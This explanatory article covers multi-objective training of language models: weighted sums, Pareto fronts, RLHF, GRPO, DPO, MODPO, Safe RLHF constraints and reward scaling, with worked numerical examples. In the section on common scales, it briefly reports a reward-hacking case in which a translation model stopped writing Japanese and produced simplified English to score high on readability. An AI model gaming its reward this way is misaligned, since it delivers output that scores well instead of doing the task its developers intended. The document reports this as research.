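# Balancing several training objectives, and steering language models by preference weights

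## Background on training one model for several objectives

Multi-objective training optimizes a model for several measures at once, when improving one can worsen another. An image compressor should keep pictures sharp and files small. A chatbot should be helpful while avoiding dangerous instructions. The usual method is to give each objective a weight and train on the weighted sum, which produces a model with one fixed balance. Much recent research aims to build a language model that shifts its balance on request, so that one user can ask for 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness and another user for the reverse.

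### Losses, gradients and the weighted sum

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training uses a loss, a number that falls as the network's output improves. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and so points in the direction of steepest increase. The training program moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, then repeats the process with fresh examples, typically many thousands of times.

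Image compression is a simple case with two losses. Dosovitskiy (2020), in *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training*, describes it this way. One loss measures distortion, meaning how far the reconstructed picture departs from the original, and the other measures the size of the compressed file. Both should be low, but a smaller file holds less of the picture. The standard approach is to minimise a single combined loss:

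combined loss = w₁ × distortion + w₂ × file size

With a large w₁, training yields better pictures in bigger files. With a large w₂ it yields the opposite.

A weighted sum of the objectives, also called linear scalarization, combines n objectives using a list of n non-negative numbers that sum to one, such as (0.8, 0.2) for two objectives. These weights are different from the network's parameters, which are also called weights. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the separate gradients, so an existing training program needs almost no changes. Two of the separate gradients conflict when they point more than 90 degrees apart, which means that a small step for one objective alone makes the other worse. Units also matter. If file size is measured in bytes and distortion is between 0 and 1, equal weights give distortion almost no influence on the result.

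### Dominance, the Pareto front and hypervolume

Suppose an engineer has trained four compressors and measured both losses in convenient units, lower being better.

| Compressor | Distortion | File size | Weighted sum at (0.5, 0.5) | Weighted sum at (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| R | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| S | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Q is a better choice than S because it has less distortion and a smaller file. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) gives the general definition that one solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and the two do not have identical losses. A solution that nothing dominates is Pareto optimal. The Pareto front is the set of losses of all Pareto-optimal solutions, here those of P, Q and R. Choosing between P and Q requires knowing how much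 distortion matters relative to file size, and Sener and Koltun note that this information is usually missing.

In a real problem, the candidates are all possible settings of the network's parameters, which are too many to list. The "fronts" in published charts are therefore the undominated points among the models researchers have trained, and a better method may push them outwards.

The weighted sum adds the missing information about how much each objective matters. Equal weights select Q, (0.8, 0.2) selects P, and (0.2, 0.8) selects R, but no weights select S. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) gives the general reason. When every weight is positive, any solution that dominated the one with the best weighted sum would have an even better sum, so the one with the best sum must be Pareto optimal. If a weight is zero, a dominated solution can tie for the best sum. At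 (1, 0), for example, a compressor with distortion 1 and file size 9 ties with P, although P has the same distortion and a smaller file size.

Researchers often use hypervolume to compare whole sets of trade-offs. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) defines it for two objectives as the area that a method's results dominate, measured from a shared reference point. If the reference point is (5, 5), a bad value on both losses, Q dominates the square between (2, 2) and (5, 5), which has area 9. P and R each add a strip of area 1 that Q does not reach, and S adds nothing, so the four compressors together have a hypervolume of 11.

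The choice of reference point can change which set of solutions has the larger hypervolume. Measured from (5, 5), Q alone has a hypervolume of 9, and P and R together have 7. Measured from (10, 10), Q has 64 and P and R have 72, because a distant reference point favors extreme solutions. Hypervolume also does not depend on which weighting produced which point, so a steerable model could have a high hypervolume and still give users the wrong balance for the weights they typed.

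### How preferences train a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response y to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x), and a model described this way is called a policy. After its initial training on large amounts of text, the model tends to continue a question with more questions, so developers first train it on examples of instructions and good answers. They then train it further on human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard procedure, RLHF, in which developers collect human comparisons of responses, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model to earn a high reward.

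The reward model is needed because nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, r(x, y). To fit it, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of two gives it 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the comparisons, which pushes the chosen response's reward up relative to the rejected one's. The probabilities and the loss depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to the rewards of every response to a prompt changes neither. A reward of zero therefore has no meaning on its own.

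For several objectives the method repeats. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, describe data in which each pair of responses carries a separate label for each objective, since the more helpful response may well be the more harmful one. One reward model per objective follows, and then a weighted sum:

r_w(x, y) = w₁ r₁(x, y) + w₂ r₂(x, y) + …

Rewards use the same arithmetic as losses, except that higher values are better instead of lower ones. Some rewards don't need a learned model. In one task, Karouzos and Aletras compute the first reward by checking a maths answer against the reference solution, and the second by counting how many of two constraints on format, length or word use the response meets.

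#### The KL penalty

A policy that simply chases reward tends to find text that scores well and reads badly, because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling the text it learned from. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and runs of special characters among the symptoms. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage. Training then maximises

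average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference model give identical probabilities, and it grows quickly if the policy favours responses that are very unlikely under the reference model. A large penalty weight β keeps the policy close to the reference model. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty also helps to preserve variety, since without it the policy may collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

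#### Policy gradients and GRPO

Generating text means picking discrete tokens, so the training program cannot differentiate the reward through the text in the ordinary way. Policy-gradient methods instead sample responses, score them, and change the parameters so that responses with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely. The size and direction of each change depend on the advantage, which is the response's score minus a baseline. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the baseline. It also limits how much changing the policy in one update can improve the training objective.

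Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the second network. In the version that the Chinese developer DeepSeek gives in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the program samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes for each one

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If one of four answers to a maths problem is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If two are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on updates and puts the KL penalty directly into the loss. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger on prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, which may be undesirable, although a hard problem with one lucky success can also be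 the most instructive.

### The best policy for a weighted reward

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues derive it for any reward function, so it holds for a weighted sum of rewards as well. For a single prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y|x) [ r_w(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ],

with the sum running over all possible responses y. Since r_w equals β log exp(r_w / β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

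−β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) exp(r_w(x, y) / β) ] ).

The expression in square brackets is positive, but over all responses it does not add up to one. Call its total Z(x) and divide by it. The result is a proper probability distribution:

π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r_w(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The quantity to maximise can be written as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_w). The first term does not depend on the policy π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π_w are identical. The best policy is therefore π_w, whose probabilities are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by exp(weighted reward / β), then rescaled to sum to one.

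In a two-response example, the reference model assigns A and B equal probability. A is helpful and somewhat risky, with (helpful, harmless) rewards of (2, 0), and B is cautious, with rewards of (0, 1). At weights (0.5, 0.5), the weighted rewards are 1 for A and 0.5 for B. With β = 1, the probability of A is e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.5), or 0.62. At weights (0.2, 0.8), the weighted rewards are 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B, and the probability of A falls to 0.40. The table adds the two extreme weightings and two other values of β.

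| Weights (helpful, harmless) | Weighted reward of A | Weighted reward of B | Probability of A, β = 0.1 | Probability of A, β = 1 | Probability of A, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

A and B are equally likely when helpfulness has a weight of one third and harmlessness two thirds, because the helpfulness rewards differ by 2 and the harmlessness rewards by only 1. A weight of 0.5 therefore does not mean that half the responses will be helpful ones. The probabilities also depend on the reference model. If it gave A a probability of 0.9, the best policy at (0.2, 0.8) and β = 1 would still choose A 86% of the time, even though B has the higher weighted reward.

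β has the largest effect. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.8) takes the probability of A from 0.62 to 0.40 at β = 1, almost from one to zero at β = 0.1, and hardly anywhere at β = 10. With no penalty at all the best policy would be a switch, always A when helpfulness has more than a third of the weight and always B when it has less. A user who turns the dial and sees little change may therefore be dealing with a strong KL penalty and perfectly good training. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so neither number means much without the other.

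Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which requires far too much computation for real text, and a real network may be unable to represent the ideal policy π_w exactly. Policy-gradient training uses sampled responses to approach π_w.

#### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found another use for the same formula. Solved for the reward, it reads r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards, and the awkward term with Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

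−log σ( β log[ π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ] − β log[ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ] ).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that it matched or beat PPO-based training on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue. A known weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. Lambert notes that training can therefore lower the probability of both, with the freed probability going to responses that appear nowhere in the data. This is one suggested reason why methods that sample fresh responses can do better. DPO also expects a single verdict on each pair, so when the helpfulness and harmlessness labels disagree, a developer needs another rule to apply the preference weights.

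### Serving many weightings

Each method described so far produces one policy for one weighting. On this basis, *One Model for All* (2026) distinguishes alignment, meaning optimisation towards a fixed preference that the developer chose, from controllability, meaning that behaviour varies systematically with a preference that the user states.

Researchers call the second kind of adjustment steering. Here the term means conditioning a model's responses on weights that the user supplies, as Lee and colleagues specify. In other work it means editing a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Lee and colleagues put the weights into the prompt as a phrase of the form "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The percentages are coefficients in a weighted sum, though a user could reasonably take them to mean something else. They asked their trained model which animals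 one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, elk, bear and others. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer.

The obvious way to offer a choice of weightings is to train a separate model for each one. Dosovitskiy objected to this in image work because the developer has to keep many models, during and after training, to solve nearly the same problem. The number of models also grows quickly with the number of objectives. If weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weightings of two objectives, 66 of three and 286 of four.

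Large developers do train sets of specialist models, but on a smaller scale and for a different purpose, which is to merge skills such as coding and mathematics. Lambert reports nine specialists for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The developers then distil the specialists into one final model, which learns from their evaluations of its own outputs. This does not by itself let the user set the weighting of objectives.

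The practical task is to serve many weightings without a training run for each. One approach is to train a few specialists and combine them at the requested weights. Another is to train a single conditioned model that takes the weighting as an input. With a 7-billion-parameter model and two objectives, Lee and colleagues needed 101.94 GPU hours to train eleven specialists, or a little over nine hours each, and 8.95 GPU hours to train one conditioned model.

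## Deciding what a preference weighting means

A request for 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness does not yet define a training problem. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply in practice. Researchers have read such requests in at least four ways, and the reading affects which model training produces. They have treated the numbers as multipliers in a weighted sum, as a ratio between the final losses, as target scores, and as minimum standards that training may not trade away.

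### Multipliers, ratios and targets

Most work on language models uses the weights as multipliers. Training maximises w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the scores on two objectives, so the weights set an exchange rate between them. At 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, one point of harmlessness is worth four points of helpfulness. The final scores also depend on how easy each objective is to improve, so a small weight on harmlessness may achieve nearly all of it, or a large weight may gain little. Multipliers suit a developer who knows what a point on each scale is worth, for example because both scores convert to money.

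Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks*, compared multipliers with a reading in which the weights fix a ratio between the final losses:

w₁L₁ = w₂L₂ = …

Each weighting then corresponds to a ray, a straight line from the origin in the space of losses, and the goal of training is to reach the point where the ray meets the Pareto front. At (0.8, 0.2), the first loss should be a quarter of the second. Compressor P from the background section, with losses of 1 and 4, lies on that ray and also has the lowest weighted sum at (0.8, 0.2). This agreement is a coincidence, because if P's file size were 3, P would still have the lowest weighted sum but would no longer lie on the ray. Navon and colleagues note that it is unclear in general which multipliers lead to a desired ray.

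Ratios of learned rewards mean little, unlike ratios of errors in the same unit, such as the errors in two distances that a vision model estimates. Adding 10 to every helpfulness reward changes the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness, but leaves all comparisons between responses unchanged.

A request can also name target scores, say 5 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness. Training then minimises a distance such as

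λ₁|r₁ − t₁| + λ₂|r₂ − t₂|,

where t₁ and t₂ are the targets and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each miss matters. *MetaAligner* (2024) includes a comparison method of this kind. On a dataset with scores from 1 to 5, all four targets were 5. On another dataset, where the scores came from reward models and had no common range, each target was the highest score in the training data. Targets work best on scales that users understand, such as length or reading level, and some conditioned models read them directly from the prompt. Users can easily ask for a combination that no model can reach. They can also ask for too little: a target of 3, taken literally, makes a model worse on purpose when it could have scored 5 at no cost to anything else.

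### Floors and constrained training

A floor keeps one objective above a minimum while training improves another as far as it can. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early example for language models. Its crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmfulness separately, and agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall verdict.

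An ordinary reward model r was trained on the helpfulness judgments, and a cost model c was trained on the harmfulness judgments. The cost model has an additional loss term that pushes costs above zero for responses labelled harmful and below zero for the rest. Zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, which gives the floor a fixed reference point.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the requirement as c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and response. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they trained on a weaker condition:

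maximise average r, subject to average c + d ≤ 0,

where the constant d sets how strict the limit is. An average lets safe responses offset harmful ones. With d = 0, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 just meet the limit.

To solve this problem, the training program maximises average r − λ(average c + d). The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. It rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that take images, gives the update as

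ln λ_new = ln λ + α λ J_C,

where J_C is the measured cost relative to its limit and α is a step size. The program also divides the combined loss by 1 + λ, so helpfulness has a weight of 1 / (1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ / (1 + λ). At λ = 1 the weights are equal, and at λ = 4 they are 0.2 and 0.8. In effect, the developer chooses the limit and training finds the weighting that meets it.

Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed ones between 0.01 and 100. The very low and very high ones improved one objective but worsened the other. Multipliers of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable one, with GPT-4 as the judge. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses to their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. Each round also added new preference data, and the later rounds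 added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so the constraint alone does not explain the drop.

For an ideal policy with a KL penalty, fixed weights can reach any outcome that a floor can. The best policy under the constraint is proportional to π_ref exp((r − λc) / β), which is also the best policy for a fixed multiplier equal to the final λ. An adjustable multiplier saves the developer from searching for that value, and it can change during training as the policy becomes safer.

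Later work has tried to make the floor more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and requires the model to meet it with high probability. Agnihotri and colleagues constrain a pessimistic estimate of each secondary objective, because an estimate from limited data can make a policy appear to pass when it doesn't. However, their method regularly resets each threshold to a fraction of what an earlier policy achieved, which helps find points on the Pareto front but makes the thresholds unsuitable as safety standards. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters.

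### Which objectives a user may turn down

Whether an objective needs a floor depends largely on who bears the consequences. A user who asks for fewer jokes, shorter answers or less background lives with the result, so a weight is enough. A weight is also mostly enough for caution about the user's own risks, since an experienced climber may reasonably want fewer warnings. Instructions for making a weapon endanger other people, and the user cannot consent on their behalf, so caution there needs a floor. Accuracy also needs a floor, since someone who asks for a friendlier tone is probably not agreeing to false statements.

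In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can pay for any harm unless helpfulness has no weight at all. At equal weights, a response with (helpful, harmless) rewards of (5, −4) beats a refusal with rewards of (0, 0). A developer could instead let users set the weights and keep control of the limit:

maximise w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, subject to cost ≤ limit.

For the most serious harms the limit should apply to each response, because an average permits occasional disasters.

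Datasets usually give "harmlessness" a single score, which can rise both when a model declines to list animals one can hunt and when it declines to help with a murder. A developer would have to score these two kinds of refusal separately before letting users turn one of them down.

### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

Suppose three responses to a prompt have rewards A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another, so all three are Pareto optimal. But a weighted sum never selects C. If the weights sum to 1, C always scores 0.4, while the larger weight is at least 0.5, so either A or B scores higher.

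A policy can also choose at random. A coin flip between A and B averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both objectives, so maximizing the weighted sum loses nothing on average by ignoring C. But each user sees only one response, always an extreme one, and a user who asked for a balance would probably have preferred C.

Tchebycheff scalarization (also spelled Chebyshev) can select C. It minimises the worst weighted shortfall from an ideal point z:

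maxᵢ wᵢ |zᵢ − rᵢ|.

The table uses equal weights and an ideal point of (1, 1).

| Choice | Rewards | Weighted sum (higher is better) | Worst weighted shortfall (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Coin flip between A and B, judged by its average | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Among the three single responses, C has the smallest shortfall when the first weight is between 0.375 and 0.625. If the program applies the formula to average rewards, the coin flip has an even smaller shortfall. The program favours C only if it computes the shortfall for each response separately, which gives the coin flip an average shortfall of 0.5 whatever the weights.

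*Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) describes the weighted sum and the Tchebycheff formula as two ends of one family,

( Σ (wᵢ |zᵢ − rᵢ|)^p )^(1/p).

At p = 1, minimising this is the same as maximising the weighted sum if no reward exceeds its ideal value. As p grows, the largest shortfall counts for more, and at p = ∞ only the largest counts.

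The Tchebycheff formula can find every Pareto-optimal solution even when the problem is not convex, although *A Framework for Controllable Pareto Front Learning with Completed Scalarization Functions* (Tran, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) says that this guarantee requires convexity. If a Pareto-optimal solution falls short of z on every objective, setting each weight in proportion to 1 / shortfall makes all its weighted shortfalls equal. Any solution with a lower maximum weighted shortfall would then fall short by less on every objective and so dominate the first solution, which is impossible because the first is Pareto-optimal.

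This weighting is hard to use in practice because it depends on the solution, which nobody knows in advance. *GaussianPSL* (2025) notes this problem and describes a modified formula meant to find where a requested ray meets the front. The ideal point can also be unknown. In the reinforcement learning experiments of *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a smoothed Tchebycheff formula gave the most robust hypervolume on strongly non-convex fronts, but the program had to estimate the ideal point during training. Learned rewards for text have the same problem because they lack a natural maximum.

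If only average scores matter, the Tchebycheff formula is unnecessary for an ideal language model, one that can assign any probabilities to its responses. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that when every objective includes the KL penalty, each Pareto-optimal policy for such a model is the best one for some weighted sum. Mixing responses fills the gaps in the front. A real network has a limited number of parameters and may be unable to represent some of these policies.

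### What Hu and colleagues proved

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, worked out exactly how limited capacity affects a simple model. The model is a linear network with one shared layer and a separate output for each of k tasks. Each output predicts one number and has its own squared error. If the shared layer has at least k units, every task can reach its lowest possible error at the same time. The Pareto front is then a single point, and any positive weights lead to it.

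When the shared layer has fewer units than there are tasks, the tasks compete. Hu and colleagues analysed shared layers of one unit and of k − 1 units, where k is the number of tasks. With one unit, the attainable scores form 2^(k−1) curved surfaces, or four for three tasks. A balanced solution can lie in a valley where several surfaces meet. This solution is Pareto optimal, but for any choice of weights, another solution has a better weighted sum.

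For one unit, they proved that weighted sums reach the whole front if and only if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be reversed so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. With three tasks, this condition fails exactly when the product of the three pairwise correlations is negative. A related condition applies to k − 1 units. The "only if" part assumes the front is connected and the meeting point is not on its edge, although the proof for three tasks does not need these assumptions. If the predictions came independently from a symmetric distribution, the probability of meeting the condition would shrink exponentially as tasks were added.

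They tested this on three torques from a robot-arm dataset, fitting 100,000 one-unit models with random task weights. Most solutions favoured one or two tasks, and none fell in the middle of the front. Two methods that combine the tasks' gradients differently found balanced solutions there.

The theorem does not cover non-linear networks, or layers with between one and k − 1 units. It applies to tasks that share the same inputs but have separate outputs. Helpfulness and harmlessness are scores for the same text, so a wider network can't remove the conflict between answering a dangerous question and refusing it. For language models, the theorem is a reason to check whether balanced results are missing, but it doesn't prove that they are.

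As a remedy, Hu and colleagues suggest choosing at random between two trained networks, which makes the set of attainable average losses convex. This is the same as the earlier coin flip and has the same drawback for individual users.

### Weighting losses in DPO

In DPO, a weighted sum of losses is different from a weighted sum of rewards. A developer with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels could compute one DPO loss for each set and minimise w × helpfulness loss + (1 − w) × harmlessness loss, but this does not produce the best policy for the weighted reward.

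Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, derived a loss that does, which they call MODPO. For two objectives, the best policy π_w satisfies

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ = β log(π_w / π_ref) + β log Z(x).

Suppose the labels are for objective 1, and a reward model for objective 2 is already available. Solving for r₁ gives

r₁ = (β / w₁) log(π_w / π_ref) + (β / w₁) log Z(x) − (w₂ / w₁) r₂.

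As in ordinary DPO, comparing the chosen response with the rejected one cancels the term with Z(x). Write Δ for log(π_w / π_ref) of the chosen response minus the same quantity for the rejected one. The loss is then

−log σ( (β / w₁) Δ − (w₂ / w₁) [r₂(chosen) − r₂(rejected)] ).

The second term is the margin. It corrects each label for what the other objective has to say about the same pair.

Suppose response A is better than B by 1 on helpfulness and worse by 5 on harmlessness, the weights are 0.5 each, β = 1, and the reference model gives both responses the same probability. A's weighted reward is then 2 lower than B's, so the best policy chooses A 12% of the time. MODPO learns this policy from helpfulness labels that usually favour A. When A is the chosen response, its loss is −log σ(2Δ + 5), where Δ is the log of the ratio of A's probability to B's under the policy. The policy fits the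 labels best when 2Δ + 5 equals the helpfulness difference of 1, which gives Δ = −2.

Weighting the two DPO losses instead gives a different answer. With many labels on this pair, people prefer A 73% of the time for helpfulness and 0.7% of the time for harmlessness. The weighted loss is lowest when the policy chooses A 37% of the time, the average of these percentages. If A were worse by 10 on harmlessness instead of 5, the best policy for the weighted reward would choose it only 1% of the time. The best policy for the weighted loss would still choose it 37% of the time, because once nearly everyone agrees that A is more harmful, the severity of the harm barely affects the average.

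Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on 10,000 examples from a safety dataset, with six weightings and with β at 0.1 and 0.5. MODPO gave better trade-offs than loss weighting at both values of β. In their view, this is partly because loss weighting has to learn from two noisy sets of labels at once. MODPO's trade-offs were also at least as good as those from reinforcement learning on the weighted reward, and it took 4.0 GPU hours per model compared with 13.8.

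More recent results are less favourable to MODPO. Agnihotri and colleagues compared it with their own constrained method on three objectives, using reward models to score both. MODPO's normalised scores were 0.04 for helpfulness, −0.09 for humour and 0.08 for harmlessness, while their method's were 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17.

### How β changes the response to the weights

Even a correctly trained model may respond to its weights very unevenly. In the two-response example from the background section, A has (helpful, harmless) rewards of (2, 0) and B has (0, 1). At helpfulness weight w, the weighted rewards are 2w and 1 − w, so the best policy chooses A with probability

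σ( (3w − 1) / β ).

At β = 0.1, this probability rises from about 10% to 90% as w goes from 0.26 to 0.41. Between 0.5 and 1, where a user might expect half of the effect, it rises only from 99% to 100%. At β = 0.01, the same rise from 10% to 90% happens between 0.326 and 0.341. At β = 1, the change is gradual, but the probability stays between 27% and 88% whatever the weighting. A developer therefore has to choose between a wide range of behaviour and gradual control over it.

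Jiang and colleagues derived a general formula for a single prompt. The speed at which the average scores move along the Pareto front as w changes is

(1 / β) × √(w² + (1 − w)²) × variance of (r₁ − r₂),

where the variance is over the policy's own responses. It is large while the policy still divides its probability between responses that the objectives rank differently, and close to zero once the policy has settled on one of them. Evenly spaced weights therefore usually give unevenly spaced results.

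One remedy is to redefine the preference weight so that 0.5 stands for the point halfway along the Pareto front. The method trains models at several weights, measures the distances between their scores, and chooses new weights to make those distances more equal. It was tested on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with half a billion parameters, β = 0.05, and rewards for quality and faithfulness. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring results was 5.9 times the smallest. With adjusted weights it was 2.9 times, though this figure varied a lot between batches of prompts.

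Averaging over many prompts can make steering look smoother than it is. Each prompt has its own reward gaps, so its answer switches at its own weight. If these weights are spread out, the average score changes gradually as the preference weight changes, but a user who repeats one question at different weights sees the answer switch abruptly.

### Where the weights come from

A developer can choose the weights by training several models and comparing them on tests. Everyone then gets the same balance unless the developer releases more than one model. Users could state their own weights, but Agnihotri and colleagues observe that users rarely do, and few people could say how much honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness should each count in advice on a sensitive political topic.

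Liu and colleagues therefore infer the weights from the prompt. They start from responses that people preferred in existing data, on the assumption that these already strike a good balance. Several reward models score each preferred response, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

w_k = exp(r_k / T) / Σ exp(r_j / T),

where T controls how far the weights spread apart. With T = 1, scores of 2 and 1 become weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A small network then learns to predict these weights from the prompt alone.

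One 7-billion-parameter model was trained with the inferred weights and another with equal weights for every prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4o compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the win rate corrected for length was 50.4% with inferred weights and 44.8% with equal ones. On the harder Arena-Hard test, the win rates were 63.5% and 44.2%. The theorem offered in support of the method gives only lower bounds on how far each approach falls short of the best policy, so it cannot show that inferred weights fall short by less, and the case for the method depends on the experiments.

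The softmax formula also treats a high score as a sign of importance, which is doubtful. An answer to a question about bread may score high on harmlessness simply because bread isn't dangerous, which is no reason for harmlessness to dominate the answer. Adding a constant to one reward model's scores also changes the inferred weights, even though that model's comparisons between answers stay the same. And since the network takes only the prompt as input, two people who ask the same question get the same weights, even if one wants a blunt answer and the other a careful one.

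## Putting the objectives on a common scale

A weighting of (0.5, 0.5) gives two objectives equal influence only if their scores vary by similar amounts. Suppose one reward model's outputs are four times as large as they would be on the other model's scale. Training then maximises

0.5 × 4r₁ + 0.5 × r₂ = 2.5 × (0.8r₁ + 0.2r₂),

so the equal weights act like (0.8, 0.2). The factor of 2.5 acts like a weaker KL penalty. To get an even balance from this model, a user would have to ask for (0.2, 0.8).

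### Why equal weights give unequal influence

The simplest reason losses differ in scale is their units. In *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017) trained vision networks to estimate depth and identify objects in street scenes. They found that the best loss weights depended on whether depth was measured in metres, centimetres or millimetres. With a squared error, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the loss by 10,000.

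Training follows gradients, so a large loss does not always have a large influence. Adding 100 to a loss, for example, leaves its gradient unchanged. Similarly, GRPO subtracts the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt, so only the spread of rewards within the group matters. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved that when rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of their sum. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of 5.1 and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has very little influence.

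The same team trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model eventually stopped writing Japanese, and one output was a simplified English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini chose the trained model's translations over the original model's 35.6% of the time. When Ichihara and colleagues normalised each reward separately, it chose the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time.

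### Uncertainty weighting and GradNorm

Before language models, researchers mostly met this problem in vision, where they tried to compute the weights automatically. The method of Kendall and colleagues, called uncertainty weighting, assumes that each correct answer equals the network's prediction plus random noise with standard deviation σᵢ. Errors on a noisier task should count for less. For two tasks with squared errors L₁ and L₂, training minimises

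L₁ / (2σ₁²) + L₂ / (2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂,

adjusting σ₁ and σ₂ along with the network's parameters. A larger σ₁ reduces the first term, but the log σ₁ term stops it from growing without limit. For a given L₁, the best choice is σ₁² = L₁, which makes the weighted loss L₁ / (2σ₁²) equal to one half. Uncertainty weighting therefore equalises the weighted losses. Substituting the best values leaves ½ log L₁ + ½ log L₂ plus a constant, so changing the units only adds another constant and has no effect on training.

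In two pairings of depth with another task, the depth errors were 0.533 and 0.539 pixels with learned weights, and 0.573 and 0.600 pixels with the best fixed weights. A network trained on depth alone had an error of 0.640 pixels.

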